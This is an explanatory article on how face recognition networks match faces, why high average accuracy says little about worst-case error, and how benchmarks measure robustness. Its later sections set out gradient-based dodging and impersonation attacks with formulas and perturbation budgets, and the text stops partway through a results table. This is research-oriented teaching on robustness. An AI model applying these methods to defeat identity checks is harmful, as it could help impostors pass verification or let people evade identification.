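# Why face recognition that is accurate on average can fail on slightly changed inputs

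## How a neural network decides whether two photographs show the same person

Face recognition is the automatic matching of people by photographs of their faces. Phones use it to unlock, border gates use it to compare a traveller with a passport photograph, and police forces use it to identify an unknown face by comparing it with a collection of known ones. Nearly all current systems use a deep neural network, a long series of simple arithmetic steps that turns the brightness values of an image into a short list of numbers. The constants in that arithmetic, called parameters or weights, are set by training on large sets of labelled photographs. These networks rarely make mistakes on standard tests, but researchers can reverse their decisions by changing a photograph in ways a person would not notice.

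Face recognition covers two tasks. Verification, or one-to-one matching, checks whether two images show the same person. Identification, or one-to-many search, compares one image with a gallery of enrolled people. A search consists of many one-to-one comparisons, so this section starts with a single pair.

### From photograph to decision

In *Face Recognition*, a talk from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Grother (2026) gives the example of someone who scans an identity card and then photographs their own face with a phone. The software finds the face in each picture (detection), then shifts, turns and scales it so that the features land in standard positions (alignment). Deng, Guo and colleagues (2018), whose paper *ArcFace* describes a training method that many later systems use, align each face by five facial points and cut out a square of 112 by 112 pixels.

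These preparations can prevent many errors. When Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015) tested *FaceNet*, an earlier system from Google, it judged 98.87% of test pairs correctly using a fixed crop from the centre of every picture, and 99.63% when a face detector aligned the faces first. Alignment removed about two thirds of the errors with no change to the network.

The network then turns each crop into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. ArcFace reduces the 37,632 brightness values in a colour crop of 112 by 112 pixels to 512 numbers, while FaceNet produces 128. Nobody assigns these numbers a meaning such as the width of the nose; training alone determines how each number depends on the image. Both systems then treat the list as a vector and rescale it to length 1. Each face becomes a point on the surface of a sphere in 512 or 128 dimensions, so faces differ only in the direction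 of their points from the centre.

What remains is to compare two directions. Write a and b for the two embeddings and θ for the angle between them. The match score is usually the cosine of θ, which runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (a right angle) to −1 (opposite directions). Some systems use the squared distance between the points instead, where a small value means a close resemblance. For embeddings of length 1 the two measures carry the same information:

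‖a − b‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² − 2 a·b = 2 − 2 cos θ

*RobFR* (Yang, Yang et al., 2020), a software library for testing face recognition models, gives a squared-distance threshold of 1.432 for a public ArcFace model. This corresponds to a cosine of (2 − 1.432) / 2 = 0.284, or an angle of about 73.5 degrees. The system therefore classifies two photographs as the same person if their embeddings are less than about 73.5 degrees apart, and as different people otherwise.

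A cosine threshold of 0.284 is stricter than it may look. A right angle, where the cosine is zero, stands for no resemblance, and in 512 dimensions nearly all pairs of directions are close to perpendicular. The cosine between two random directions typically differs from zero by only about 0.044 (one divided by the square root of 512), and 0.284 is more than six times that. Embeddings of real faces are not random directions, so this comparison gives only a sense of scale.

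A threshold set for one model does not carry over to another. For the fifteen research models in RobFR, the best thresholds range from 1.083 to 1.683, or about 63 to 81 degrees, and commercial products use their own scales. Grother gives scores for two pictures of John Lennon taken about five years apart. A 2025 algorithm scored the pair at 0.4118, which is a strong match because fewer than one in two million impostor pairs score that high on its scale. A 2014 algorithm scored the pair at 0.562 but failed to match them, because about two in a thousand impostor pairs reach that score. A match score is therefore not the probability that two photographs show the same person, and it means little until someone has measured how often impostor pairs reach it.

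### How training arranges the faces

An untrained network has random parameters, so its embeddings are useless. Training improves them by lowering a loss, a number that is large when the embeddings of labelled photographs are in the wrong places. An optimisation procedure lowers the loss by repeatedly making small changes to all the parameters.

FaceNet's loss works on triplets: an anchor image x, a second image p of the same person, and an image n of somebody else. With f for the network, the loss of one triplet is

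max(0, ‖f(x) − f(p)‖² − ‖f(x) − f(n)‖² + 0.2)

Suppose the anchor image is at a squared distance of 0.9 from another image of the same person and 1.0 from an image of a stranger. The matching image is already closer, but the loss is still 0.1 because the gap is smaller than the margin of 0.2. Training keeps pulling the matching pair together and pushing the stranger away until the gap reaches the margin, after which the triplet contributes nothing. Most triplets meet the margin from the start, so Schroff and colleagues searched each batch of about 1,800 images for difficult ones. Always picking the most difficult strangers could make the network collapse early in training and give the same output for every face. They therefore also used strangers that were farther from the anchor than the matching image, but by less than the margin.

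ArcFace does without triplets and trains the network as a classifier of the people in its training set. Each of them gets a centre, a direction on the sphere that training adjusts together with the network. For an image of person y, let θ_y be the angle to that person's own centre and θ_j the angle to the centre of any other person j. The loss is

−log [ exp(s cos(θ_y + m)) / ( exp(s cos(θ_y + m)) + Σ exp(s cos θ_j) ) ]

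where the sum runs over all the other people, the scale s is 64 and the margin m is 0.5 radians, or about 28.6 degrees. Without m this would be the ordinary loss for classifiers, applied to angles.

Suppose an image lies 40 degrees from its own centre and 60 degrees from the only serious rival. The cosines are 0.766 and 0.5. Multiplied by 64, they give the right person a lead of 17, so the loss is practically zero and training without the margin would leave the image where it is. With the margin, the formula treats the 40 degrees as 68.6, whose cosine of 0.364 is below the rival's 0.5. The loss rises to about 8.7, and training keeps moving the image towards its centre. Deng and colleagues report that the average angle between an image and its centre starts near 90 degrees and ends near 30.

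ArcFace's inventors also compared losses on the same network and training images. On AgeDB-30, a test with large age differences, ArcFace reached 95.15% accuracy, the ordinary classifier loss 92.33% and a triplet loss 89.98%. On an easier test, all three scored within about half a percentage point of one another. Because the inventors ran the comparison themselves and used their own version of the triplet loss, it is better evidence for the value of an angular margin than for a ranking of finished systems.

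After training, Deng and colleagues discard the centres and keep only the function from images to embeddings, which contains no list of people. Verification compares two outputs of that function, so it can be applied to people the network never saw. It presumably works for them because separating some 85,000 people, as in Deng and colleagues' larger training set, requires features that vary among faces in general. But nothing in the loss guarantees that the network will learn such features. Schroff and colleagues complained of earlier classifier-based systems that "one has to hope" their features would suit new faces, and formally the same is true of ArcFace.

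A good deal of evidence supports this hope. Both groups tested their networks on people who were not in the training data. In one such test, ArcFace embeddings lay on average 28 degrees from the centre of the same person's images, while each person's centre lay on average 67 degrees from the nearest other person's centre.

### Two ways to be wrong

The system can make two kinds of error. The false match rate is the share of impostor pairs (photographs of different people) that it wrongly accepts because their score reaches the threshold. The false non-match rate is the share of genuine pairs (photographs of the same person) that it wrongly rejects because their score falls below the threshold.

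Suppose five genuine pairs have cosines of 0.71, 0.58, 0.46, 0.33 and 0.25, and five impostor pairs have cosines of 0.30, 0.22, 0.10, 0.02 and −0.05. At a threshold of 0.284, the system rejects one genuine pair and accepts one impostor pair, so the false non-match rate and the false match rate are both 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.35 eliminates the false matches but increases the false non-match rate to 40%. Lowering it to 0.20 lets every genuine pair pass but increases the false match rate to 40%. No threshold can eliminate both kinds of error as long as the genuine and impostor scores overlap. Grother therefore describes the threshold as a matter of policy for the system's owner.

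The same threshold can also produce different false match rates for different groups of people. Grother reports the rates among men aged 20 to 35, sorted by country of birth, for an algorithm with a nominal rate of about 1 in 33,000. When both men came from the same region, the rate ranged from about 1 in 24,000 to about 1 in 1,550, and twins are even harder to tell apart.

The best-known research test, Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), hides this trade-off because its score combines both kinds of error. LFW is a collection of 13,233 photographs of 5,749 people, from which its creators drew a few thousand genuine and impostor pairs in ten groups. The tester chooses the threshold that works best on nine groups, applies it to the tenth, and repeats this until each group has been tested. The score is the average share of correct decisions. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems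 adversarial attacks* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026) reports that accuracy on LFW has risen from 97% to above 99.8%.

The best scores on LFW are already close to 100%. When Schroff and colleagues inspected FaceNet's 13 false rejections on LFW, they found that five were labelling mistakes in the test. The score also depends heavily on which pairs are chosen. An ArcFace model that scored 99.82% on LFW scored 95.45% on a version with larger age gaps between pictures of the same person, and 92.08% on a version with larger differences in pose.

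### Why a search needs a lower false match rate

A few thousand pairs cannot reveal an error that strikes once in a million comparisons. For unlocking a phone that may not matter much. For a search it matters a great deal, because every person in the gallery is another chance of a false match. The expected number of false matches in one search is simply the false match rate times the size of the gallery:

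| False match rate per comparison | One comparison | Gallery of 1.6 million | Gallery of 12 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.001 | 1,600 | 12,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.000001 | 1.6 | 12 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.000000001 | 0.0016 | 0.012 |

A false match rate that would be excellent at a border gate yields a dozen wrong people per search in a gallery of 12 million, the size Grother uses in his demonstrations. This calculation assumes that all strangers are equally likely to match, but siblings and people enrolled under two names increase the number of wrong matches.

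The 67-degree angle between a person and the nearest other person in LFW is smaller than the 73.5-degree threshold used for verification. The two figures come from different ArcFace networks, so they are not exactly comparable. Still, they suggest that even among only a few thousand people, a typical person has a neighbour whom a verification threshold would accept as the same person.

A stricter threshold rejects more genuine matches. Deng and colleagues tried their method on a test that compares 274,000 images of LFW people with a gallery of 1.58 million other images. They scored single comparisons at a false match rate of one in a billion, and searches at a false positive rate of one in a thousand. These rates are roughly consistent, because each search makes about 1.58 million comparisons, which at one in a billion gives about 0.0016 false matches per search. The combination of network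 and training data that had reached 99.83% on LFW accepted 78.6% of genuine pairs, and its searches succeeded 81% of the time.

Some users avoid the problem by setting no threshold. In a police investigation, the system can return the highest-scoring candidates, correct or not, for a person to review. According to slides from NIST, thresholds are for automated uses, such as aircraft boarding, in which false positives must be rare and people seldom step in.

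### Current error rates

NIST runs the most widely cited independent evaluation, the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation. Developers submit their algorithms, and NIST tests them on images the developers never see. For one-to-one matching, it commonly fixes the false match rate at 1 in a million and reports the false non-match rate at that setting. Results also depend on the type of image. According to ROC (2025), an American vendor, the "visa-border" test matches visa application photographs against live captures at the border, while "border-border" matches live captures against earlier border images.

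When the company Iris ID first entered the one-to-one evaluation, its algorithm had a false non-match rate of 1.08% on border-border images, at a false match rate of 1 in a million, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. This means it failed to match about one genuine pair in 93. It ranked 112th among more than 350 algorithms, so the leaders do better, though how much better depends on the images. On visa photographs, which are generally high quality, an undated page by the vendor Neurotechnology gives false non-match rates of 0.06% for the best algorithm and 0.32% for its own, again at a false match rate of 1 in a million. The page may well be older than 2025, and its figures cannot be compared directly with those for border images.

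Grother attributes the remaining errors to very poor image quality, long-term ageing, children's faces and injury. He says recognition works within a "capture envelope" of acceptable pose, lighting, sharpness and similar conditions. Outside it, a system can falsely match two people as well as miss a true match, and he shows that images of only 32 by 24 pixels can produce high scores for two different people. He says a search with a recent leading algorithm will succeed every time if the person is in the gallery, the enrolled picture is not too old, the image has limited quality problems and nobody has manipulated it. NIST's error rates are averages over ordinary photographs and do not measure the worst that a deliberate small change could do.

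## What an accuracy figure says about slightly changed images

An accuracy figure measures how often a system was right about one fixed set of photographs. It doesn't limit how badly the system could do if those photographs changed a little. This follows from how averages work, so it applies to any classifier.

### Average error and worst-case error

Write x for a pair of images, y for the correct answer (same person or different people) and h(x) for the system's decision. The expression 1{h(x) ≠ y} equals 1 when the decision is wrong and 0 when it is right. The average error is the expected value of this expression over pairs that arise in the same way as the test pairs:

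average error = E [ 1{h(x) ≠ y} ]

An accuracy of 99.7% is an average error of 0.3%. Defining the worst-case error also requires a distance d, which measures how far a changed pair x′ is from the original, and a perturbation budget ε, which is the largest distance the test allows.

worst-case error = E [ max 1{h(x′) ≠ y} over all x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε ]

This formula counts an error for a pair if the system gets any version within the budget wrong. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) gives both formulas for any measure of loss. Worst-case accuracy is one minus the worst-case error.

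Suppose a system gets 18 of 6,000 test pairs wrong, and small changes to the images could make it get another 1,200 wrong. Its average error is 0.3% and its worst-case error is 20.3%. The worst-case error is never lower than the average error, because the allowed changes include leaving the pair as it is. *Adversarial robustness for latent models* (2021) calls the difference between them the boundary risk. A low average error does not guarantee that this difference is small.

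A simple example shows how far worst-case error can exceed average error. Suppose the correct answer is "yes" for every number between 0 and 1, and a rule gives "yes" except on 1,000 narrow spikes, where it gives "no". Each spike is 0.000001 wide, and their centres are 0.001 apart, at 0.0005, 0.0015 and so on. Together they cover 1,000 × 0.000001 = 0.001 of the interval, so the rule is wrong about 0.1% of numbers drawn at random. But every number is within 0.0005 of a spike, so the worst-case error with a budget of 0.0005 is 100%. With a budget of 0.0001, it is 20.1%.

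If the same errors are gathered into a single block of width 0.001 in the middle of the interval, the average error is still 0.1%, but the worst-case error with a budget of 0.0005 is only 0.2%. Two rules with identical accuracy can therefore differ by a factor of 500 in worst-case error. Making the spikes thinner can bring the average error arbitrarily close to zero while the worst-case error stays at 100%.

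The example proves only that we cannot determine from accuracy alone whether a real face recognition network's errors are spread out like the spikes. Finding out requires experiments, and researchers disagree about why the errors might be spread out this way.

The worst-case formula also assumes that changes within the budget leave the correct answer the same. A large enough budget would allow one person's face to be replaced with another's, and the system would then be right to change its decision. Uesato and colleagues therefore ask for a budget small enough to keep the correct answer fixed. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) builds this requirement into its definition. A change does not count if it also alters the answer of a reference classifier, and mistakes on unchanged inputs count as ordinary errors.

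### From "99.7% accurate" to "reliable"

People seldom spell out the step from accuracy to reliability. It needs something like the following premises:

1. The system decided 99.7% of the test pairs correctly.
2. The pairs it meets in use resemble the test pairs.
3. All errors matter about equally.
4. Nobody chooses the images in order to obtain a particular decision.
5. Therefore, the system is reliable in use.

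If the premises are true, the conclusion is reasonable. Someone who unlocks their own phone in ordinary light is close to this situation.

The accuracy figure itself is usually measured reliably. An accuracy of 99.7% on the 6,000 pairs of LFW means 18 mistakes. If the pairs are independent, chance alone would move the figure by only about 0.14 percentage points either way.

The assumption that test images resemble those in the intended use is stronger. LFW consists of natural photographs, and ArcFace already lost several points of accuracy on the versions with larger differences in age or pose. *Labeled Faces in the Wild*, the collection's home page, warns that it was published to help research and not to vet commercial algorithms before deployment. Testers can at least partly correct for this by collecting pictures closer to the intended use.

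LFW accuracy gives the same weight to a phone that rejects its owner and a bank that admits a stranger, but an operator can look at the two error rates separately and weight each by the harm it causes. Even then, as Uesato and colleagues point out, a model with a low expected error may still do arbitrarily badly on any single input, which matters where even one catastrophic failure is unacceptable.

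The argument fails at the fourth premise. An impostor can look at the system and the image before deciding what to change, rather than drawing a photograph at random from the population. He can fool the rule with the spikes every time, although it is correct for 99.9% of numbers. A larger test set would not reveal this, because it would only estimate the 0.1% more precisely. Reweighting the errors would not reveal it either, because a weighted average is still an average over inputs that nobody chose. If someone can choose the inputs, the relevant quantity is the worst-case error, which requires a separate measurement.

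### Natural variation and random noise

Robustness to natural variation means that a system copes with what cameras, weather and time do to a picture, such as blur, poor lighting, a turned head or an older face. Random noise changes the pixels without regard to the face or the network. A chosen perturbation is a change that somebody selected because it makes the system err. Tests of natural variation and of random noise still measure an average, only now over the changes δ as well as over the pairs:

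error under random changes = E over pairs, E over δ [ 1{h(x + δ) ≠ y} ]

If every δ is within the budget, this error cannot exceed the worst-case error, but it can be much lower. For example, if a number on the unit interval is shifted by a random amount of up to 0.0005 in either direction, the rule with the spikes still errs about 0.1% of the time, whereas it errs every time if the shift is chosen from the same range to cause an error.

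*OODFace* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest recent benchmark of this kind. It applies 20 corruptions (such as fog, blur, noise and compression) and 10 changes of appearance, each at five levels of severity, to three public test sets, and tests 19 open models and three commercial services on the resulting images. The table shows the percentage of LFW pairs that four of the models classified correctly, averaged over the severity levels.

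| Model | Unchanged | Mean of 20 corruptions | Salt-and-pepper noise | Aged by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaFace | 99.83 | 95.20 | 87.13 | 96.60 |
| TopoFR | 99.78 | 92.49 | 70.70 | 96.19 |
| ArcFace | 99.50 | 95.16 | 88.90 | 96.00 |
| FaceNet | 99.23 | 92.51 | 76.74 | 95.22 |

AdaFace did best on average, yet its error rate rose about 28-fold, from 0.17% to 4.8%. Accuracy on unchanged images did not predict these losses well. TopoFR made fewer than a third as many mistakes as FaceNet on the original photographs, but was only about as accurate as FaceNet on the corrupted ones. Under salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, TopoFR's accuracy fell to 70.7%, where guessing would give 50%. Other corruptions did almost no harm. A shift in colour, for example, lowered AdaFace's accuracy by 0.02 percentage points.

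The strength of the salt-and-pepper noise is uncertain. Kang and colleagues state that it affects between 0.01% and 0.5% of pixels, or about 1 to 63 pixels in a 112 by 112 crop. Their impulse noise, a very similar corruption, affects 3% to 27% of pixels yet does less damage. The salt-and-pepper figures may be fractions, 0.01 to 0.5, in which case the noise would affect 1% to 50% of pixels. The drop to 70.7% is therefore not good evidence that changing a few pixels is enough to make a network fail.

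ArcFace decided 93.2% of pairs correctly under the benchmark's strong Gaussian noise, whose standard deviation runs from 0.08 to 0.38 of the brightness range, or about 20 to 97 of the 255 brightness steps. It could still fail on a far smaller change, because the effect of a change may depend on more than its size. In the rule with the spikes, a large random step usually lands between two spikes, while a tiny chosen step lands on one.

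Kang and colleagues' data suggest that robustness to noise and robustness to chosen perturbations are separate properties. They included seven models that other researchers had trained on adversarial examples, which are inputs with perturbations chosen to cause errors. These models did worse than ordinary ones on corrupted images. The best averaged 82.8%, against 93.3% for an ordinary model with the ArcFace loss. Part of this gap came from lower accuracy on unchanged images, where the adversarially trained model scored only 94.9%, but corruption also reduced its accuracy more.

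The commercial services failed in a different way, often by returning no result, usually because the software found no face. Over the 20 corruptions, this happened for about 20% of the samples with Tencent's service and 35% with Aliyun's. Kang and colleagues count each of these as a failure, which brings Tencent's accuracy down from 99.75% to 78.61%. When Tencent's service did return a result, it was right 96.71% of the time. Which figure matters depends on the use, because a refusal inconveniences a genuine user but also keeps an impostor out.

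### Changes found by searching

Measuring the worst-case error is harder than applying fog or noise, because nobody can check every version of an image within the allowed amount of change. Testers instead search for a version that makes the system fail. If they find none, there may be none, or the search may have been too weak, so a measured worst-case error is only a lower bound on the true one. Uesato and colleagues showed how loose this bound can be when they re-examined a published defence for image classifiers. The defence had kept 75% accuracy against the perturbations in its original evaluation, but a better search reduced its accuracy to 0%.

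In Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues (2023), *Towards Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition*, the changes are ones that people can see and describe. The study used StyleGAN, a network that turns a list of 512 numbers into a realistic picture of a face. Certain directions in the space of these lists correspond to pose, age, gender, smile and eyeglasses. Pérez and colleagues set a limit εᵢ for each attribute and allowed every combination of shifts δᵢ that satisfied

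Σ (δᵢ / εᵢ)² ≤ 1

A face that used its whole limit on age could not also change its smile. The researchers generated 100,000 people with one picture each, then searched for permitted changes to 5,000 of them that would make the system match the face to somebody else. An unchanged picture would match itself. Despite the search, ArcFace identified 84.9% of the faces correctly, and two versions of FaceNet identified 76.9% and 71.0%. In all three systems, the successful changes altered eyeglasses more than any other feature.

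These percentages depend on the set-up. When the number of people grew from 5,000 to a million, accuracy under the search fell from around 85% to around 70%, because each face had more potential false matches. ArcFace was right 98.3% of the time with a quarter of the budget, and 4.1% of the time with eight times the budget, so a worst-case figure can't be interpreted without its budget.

The choice of search mattered even more. A second method, designed to find the smallest change that causes an error, produced errors for all 5,000 faces. But for ArcFace, only three of these changes were within the permitted range, compared with about 755 from the original search. A tester who used only the second method would have reported a worst-case accuracy of 99.9%.

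The 84.9% figure could also be too pessimistic. Pérez and colleagues set the limits by looking at the generator's output and judging that the faces "arguably" still belonged to the same person. They acknowledge that the generated pictures may contain flaws and that the five directions are not fully independent, so changing one attribute can also change others. An unknown number of the altered faces may therefore no longer show the same person. Rejecting those faces is correct and should not count as an error.

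Searches are also slow, and each new system needs its own. In *A Test Suite for Efficient Robustness Evaluation of Face Recognition Systems*, Zhang and Sun (2025) tried to replace them with a fixed set of images called ROBFACE. It covers eight kinds of change: two sorts of small pixel perturbation, glasses, face masks, lighting, lens distortion, age and pose. For glasses, they started with 6,000 pairs of photographs and used a search against one system to produce about 100 versions of each pair, or some 600,000 versions. They then selected 2,334 of these so that five systems' scores on them would agree with the results of a full search on each system. A new system is tested only on the selected images, and its score is the share it still decides correctly.

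Zhang and Sun compared these scores with full searches on nine systems. The correlation ranged from 0.90 for glasses to 0.99 for masks, age, pose and lighting. Depending on the system, a full search took from about 19 minutes to almost four hours per kind of change, while ROBFACE took from 14 seconds to three minutes. A high correlation means that the suite ranks systems in nearly the right order, but the scores themselves can still be off, as they visibly were for lighting. Nine systems is also a small sample, and five of them were also used to select the images.

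In a control experiment, Zhang and Sun replaced the glasses found by search with glasses drawn at random from the same range. The correlation with the full search dropped from 0.90 to 0.19, and several systems that had differed under the search received the same score. The random test therefore gave almost no information about the worst case, even though it used the right kind of change and the right budget.

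Two tests with the same label can measure different things. Kang and colleagues vary age and pose in fixed steps for everyone, whereas Zhang and Sun search for the change in age or pose that makes a match fail. A system could therefore do well on one test and badly on the other.

A fixed suite also has a weakness because developers can train on it. Zhang and Sun deliberately trained a system on the published suite, and its score on glasses rose from 0, meaning that it got every selected image wrong, to 0.98. When they built a new suite by the same procedure from a different random starting point, the system scored only 0.52. It had improved, but only about half as much as its score on the published suite indicated. Once developers tune a system to a set of inputs, its score on that set no longer estimates its worst-case performance, even if the inputs were originally chosen as worst cases.

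### Ten faces aged by AI

Researchers at the security company Kaspersky (2026) used generative AI to make portraits look much older or younger, often so much that human observers took the two versions for different people. Software based on a widely used open-source library still matched the altered face to the original person in all ten cases. Because the software tolerated such drastic changes, changes too small to see may seem unlikely to matter.

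Kaspersky's ten successes out of ten are weak evidence about the failure rate, because a system that fails quite regularly could also produce them. A system that failed on one such face in four would still pass ten in a row about 6% of the time, so the result does not exclude even that failure rate at the usual 95% level of confidence. Kang and colleagues provide a better estimate. They tested 19 models on thousands of pairs with artificial ageing and rejuvenation, and the models were right in 93.9% to 96.6% of cases. If a model with 96.5% accuracy made all its errors by rejecting genuine pairs, which is a pessimistic assumption, it would reject about 7% of genuine pairs and still have nearly an even chance of accepting ten in a row.

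Even the losses in the larger test may have little to do with age. The same editing tool that aged the faces also opened their mouths and turned their heads, and these edits lowered accuracy about as much as ageing did. Make-up, which a different tool added, lowered AdaFace's accuracy by only 0.13 points. Much of the loss may therefore come from the way the tool redraws a face. Kang and colleagues also tested four models on real photographs of younger and older people. Accuracies were 94% to 97%, close to those on the edited images, but all these figures are multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests a small sample.

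Kaspersky also reports no impostor pairs, match scores or threshold for its test. Software that declared every pair a match would have passed the test as reported. The task was probably easier than recognising someone after many years, since each altered portrait was made from an existing photograph and may have kept its pose and lighting. There is older and better evidence on real ageing. A 2017 study found that software could still recognise 99% of face images up to six years later, according to Biometric Update's *MSU researchers investigate how aging can affect facial recognition systems*.

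The demonstration can show only that at least one face matcher still recognizes some faces after edits that mislead people. A drastic change of apparent age therefore does not always defeat the software, which matters to people who hope to hide their identity with such an edit. Maher Yamout, a security researcher at Kaspersky, calls the demonstration a proof of concept, not a large-scale study. Kaspersky also suggests that recognition systems rely on deep geometric and structural features of the face, but ten matches cannot show which features the software used.

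Kaspersky's results also do not conflict with the experiments of Pérez and colleagues or Zhang and Sun. Kaspersky's researchers made the faces look older or younger, but by their account they did not search for a version that would break the match. To test the worst case, they would have had to try many edits of each portrait, keep the one with the lowest match score, and report whether that score fell below a threshold fixed in advance.

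## How a change too small to see can reverse a match

A tester looking for an edit that breaks a match has too many to try one at a time. A colour crop has 37,632 brightness values, each a whole number from 0 to 255. If the tester may raise each value by one, lower it by one or leave it alone, there are 3 to the power of 37,632 possible versions, a number with almost 18,000 digits. But the network is only arithmetic, so the tester can use calculus to work out which way to push every value at once.

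The calculation requires the network's parameters, so it is used in white-box tests, where the attacker knows them. Kilany and Mahfouz point out that developers usually keep their parameters private. White-box results therefore show how fragile a network is, but only indirectly what an outsider could do to it.

### The size of a change

Write x for the original image, as a list of n = 37,632 values, and δ for the perturbation, the list of amounts that the tester adds to them. Researchers usually measure the size of δ with one of two norms. The maximum norm is the largest change to any single value, and the Euclidean norm combines the changes to all of them:

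‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|

‖δ‖₂ = √(Σ δᵢ²)

The perturbation budget ε limits one of these norms. The Euclidean norm grows with the number of values, n, so Yang and colleagues divide it by √n. This gives the root mean square (RMS) change, a kind of average change per value, also measured in brightness steps.

The two norms allow different changes. Moving every value by 2 steps gives a maximum norm of 2 and an RMS change of 2. Moving only ten values by 100 steps each gives a maximum norm of 100 but an RMS change of just 1.6. A budget of 2 therefore permits these ten bright or dark specks under the RMS norm but not under the maximum norm.

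Neither norm measures visibility directly. In *Measurement-driven Security Analysis of Imperceptible Impersonation Attacks*, Li, Khalil and colleagues (2020) compared increasingly perturbed versions of one face and judged that the noisy pixels become easy to spot above an RMS change of about 2 steps. At 2.7 steps they could see patterns on the forehead, nose and left cheek. They relied on their own judgement of a few pictures, not an experiment with viewers, but it suggests that a budget of 8 steps at every pixel, which is common in this research, allows changes that an attentive person would notice.

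### Following the gradient

Let x be the image that the tester may change and r the reference photograph, for example the one in a passport, which stays as it is. With f for the network, the squared distance between the two embeddings is

D(x, r) = ‖f(x) − f(r)‖²

A large distance means a low match score. To make a genuine pair fail (dodging), the tester looks for the changed image x′ with the largest distance from the reference. To make an impostor pair match (impersonation), the tester looks for the smallest:

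dodging: maximise D(x′, r) over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

impersonation: minimise D(x′, r) over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

The attempt succeeds if the distance crosses the system's threshold.

This search is guided by the gradient, written ∇D, a list of 37,632 rates of change, one for each value in the image. Each rate is how fast the distance rises or falls when that value is brightened very slightly. A positive entry means that brightening the value increases the distance, and a negative entry means that darkening it does. Backpropagation computes all the rates in one pass back through the network, so nobody has to test each value separately. Developers already use the same procedure to work out how the training loss depends on each parameter.

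Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced the simplest way of using the gradient, the fast gradient sign method. In the form that Yang and colleagues use for dodging, it is a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇D(x, r))

The sign function replaces each entry of the gradient with +1 or −1, so every brightness value moves by the full budget in the direction that increases the distance. For impersonation, the step is subtracted instead of added, to reduce the distance. Values with a weak effect move as far as those with a strong one, because the maximum norm limits each value separately and a tester gains nothing by moving any of them less. Under the Euclidean norm, the values share one budget. The step is then ε · ∇D / ‖∇D‖₂, which moves the most influential values most.

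The iterated form takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

x₍ₜ₊₁₎ = clip( x₍ₜ₎ + α · sign(∇D(x₍ₜ₎, r)) )

Here α is the step size, and "clip" moves any value that exceeds the budget back to the limit. Yang and colleagues take 20 steps of size α = 1.5ε / 20. With a budget ε of 2 brightness steps, each move is 0.15 of a brightness step. A value that always moves in the same direction reaches its limit on the fourteenth move and stays there, while other values can reverse direction when the gradient changes sign.

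If x and r are the same photograph, their distance is already at its minimum of zero, so the gradient is also zero and gives the method no direction to follow. Starting with a small random change solves this. Ordinary test pairs do not have this problem because they consist of two different photographs.

### Why tiny changes add up

For very small changes, the match score s behaves almost like a straight line. With g for the gradient of the score,

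s(x + δ) ≈ s(x) + Σ gᵢδᵢ

Suppose the tester raises or lowers every value by ε. If each change has the same sign as its gradient entry, every term in the sum is positive and the score rises by ε Σ|gᵢ|. Reversing all the signs lowers it by the same amount. If the signs are random, most of the terms cancel, and the shift averages zero with a typical (root mean square) size of ε √(Σgᵢ²).

How much this matters depends on the gradient. If its entries resemble draws from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation v, their average absolute size is v√(2/π), or about 0.8v, and the comparison becomes:

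aligned signs: ε · n · v · √(2/π)

random signs: ε · √n · v

ratio: √(2n/π) = √(2 × 37,632 / π) ≈ 155

An aligned perturbation moves the score about 155 times as far as random signs of equal size.

To put invented but plausible numbers to this, let v be 0.00001, so that changing a single value by one step typically moves the match score in the fifth decimal place. Changing all 37,632 values by one step with aligned signs moves the score by 37,632 × 0.00001 × 0.8, or about 0.30. A genuine pair with a cosine of 0.55 drops to 0.25 and fails at the ArcFace threshold of 0.284. Random changes of one step would typically move the same pair by 0.002, to 0.548 or 0.552. The same approximation gives the budget needed to reverse a decision:

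ε ≈ |s − threshold| / Σ|gᵢ|

For this pair it is 0.266 / 0.30, or about 0.89 of a brightness step.

The factor of 155 depends on the Gaussian assumption. If the gradient had only one nonzero entry, the factor would be 1, and if all entries had the same size, it would be √n, or 194. Real gradients are probably larger at the eyes and nose than in the background, which would bring the factor below 155. Under the Euclidean norm, the best direction beats a typical random direction by a factor of √n, whatever the gradient.

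The small effects of many pixel changes add up, so the total effect should shrink when fewer pixels may change. Li and colleagues saw this when they confined a perturbation to the left half of a face, and then to the top left quarter. The noise had to be clearly stronger to reach the same target, and the pattern became visible.

The straight line is only an approximation, and it must fail eventually. In the example, it predicts that a budget of 8 steps will lower the score by 2.4, but the cosine can fall by at most 2. The gradient also changes as the image changes, because networks contain many operations that work like switches, such as replacing negative intermediate results with zero, and a change to the image can flip some of them. Only measurements on real networks can show how soon this matters.

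### The smallest changes that reversed a decision

The largest set of such measurements on face matching is the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, published in 2020 and revised in 2021. It covers fifteen convolutional networks without any defence, a type now some years old that passes small filters across the image. Their accuracy on LFW ranged from 98.2% to 99.7%, using the best threshold for each network. The researchers changed the 112 by 112 pixel crops directly, after detection and alignment, so the changes did not have to remain effective after being photographed.

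For each pair of photographs, they looked for the smallest budget at which a given method reversed the decision. They first increased the budget until the method succeeded, then narrowed the gap by repeated halving. For example, if the method fails at 1 step and succeeds at 2, they next try 1.5, followed by 1.25 if it succeeds or 1.75 if it fails. After ten trials, the gap is about a thousandth of its original size. The table gives the median smallest budget over the pairs for eight of the fifteen networks, under the maximum norm and in brightness steps out of 255.

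| Network | LFW accuracy (%) | Parameters (millions) | Dodging, one step | Dodging, iterated | Impersonation, one step | Impersonation, iterated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SphereFace | 98.2 | 28.1 | 1.31 | 1.06 | 1.11 | 0.92 |
| FaceNet | 99.2 | 27.9 | 1.75 | 1.17 | 2.14 | 1.31 |
| ShuffleNetV1 | 99.5 | 1.5 | 2.02 | 1.28 | 0.97 | 0.77 |
| MobileFace | 99.5 | 1.2 | 1.98 | 1.44 | 1.12 | 0.94 |
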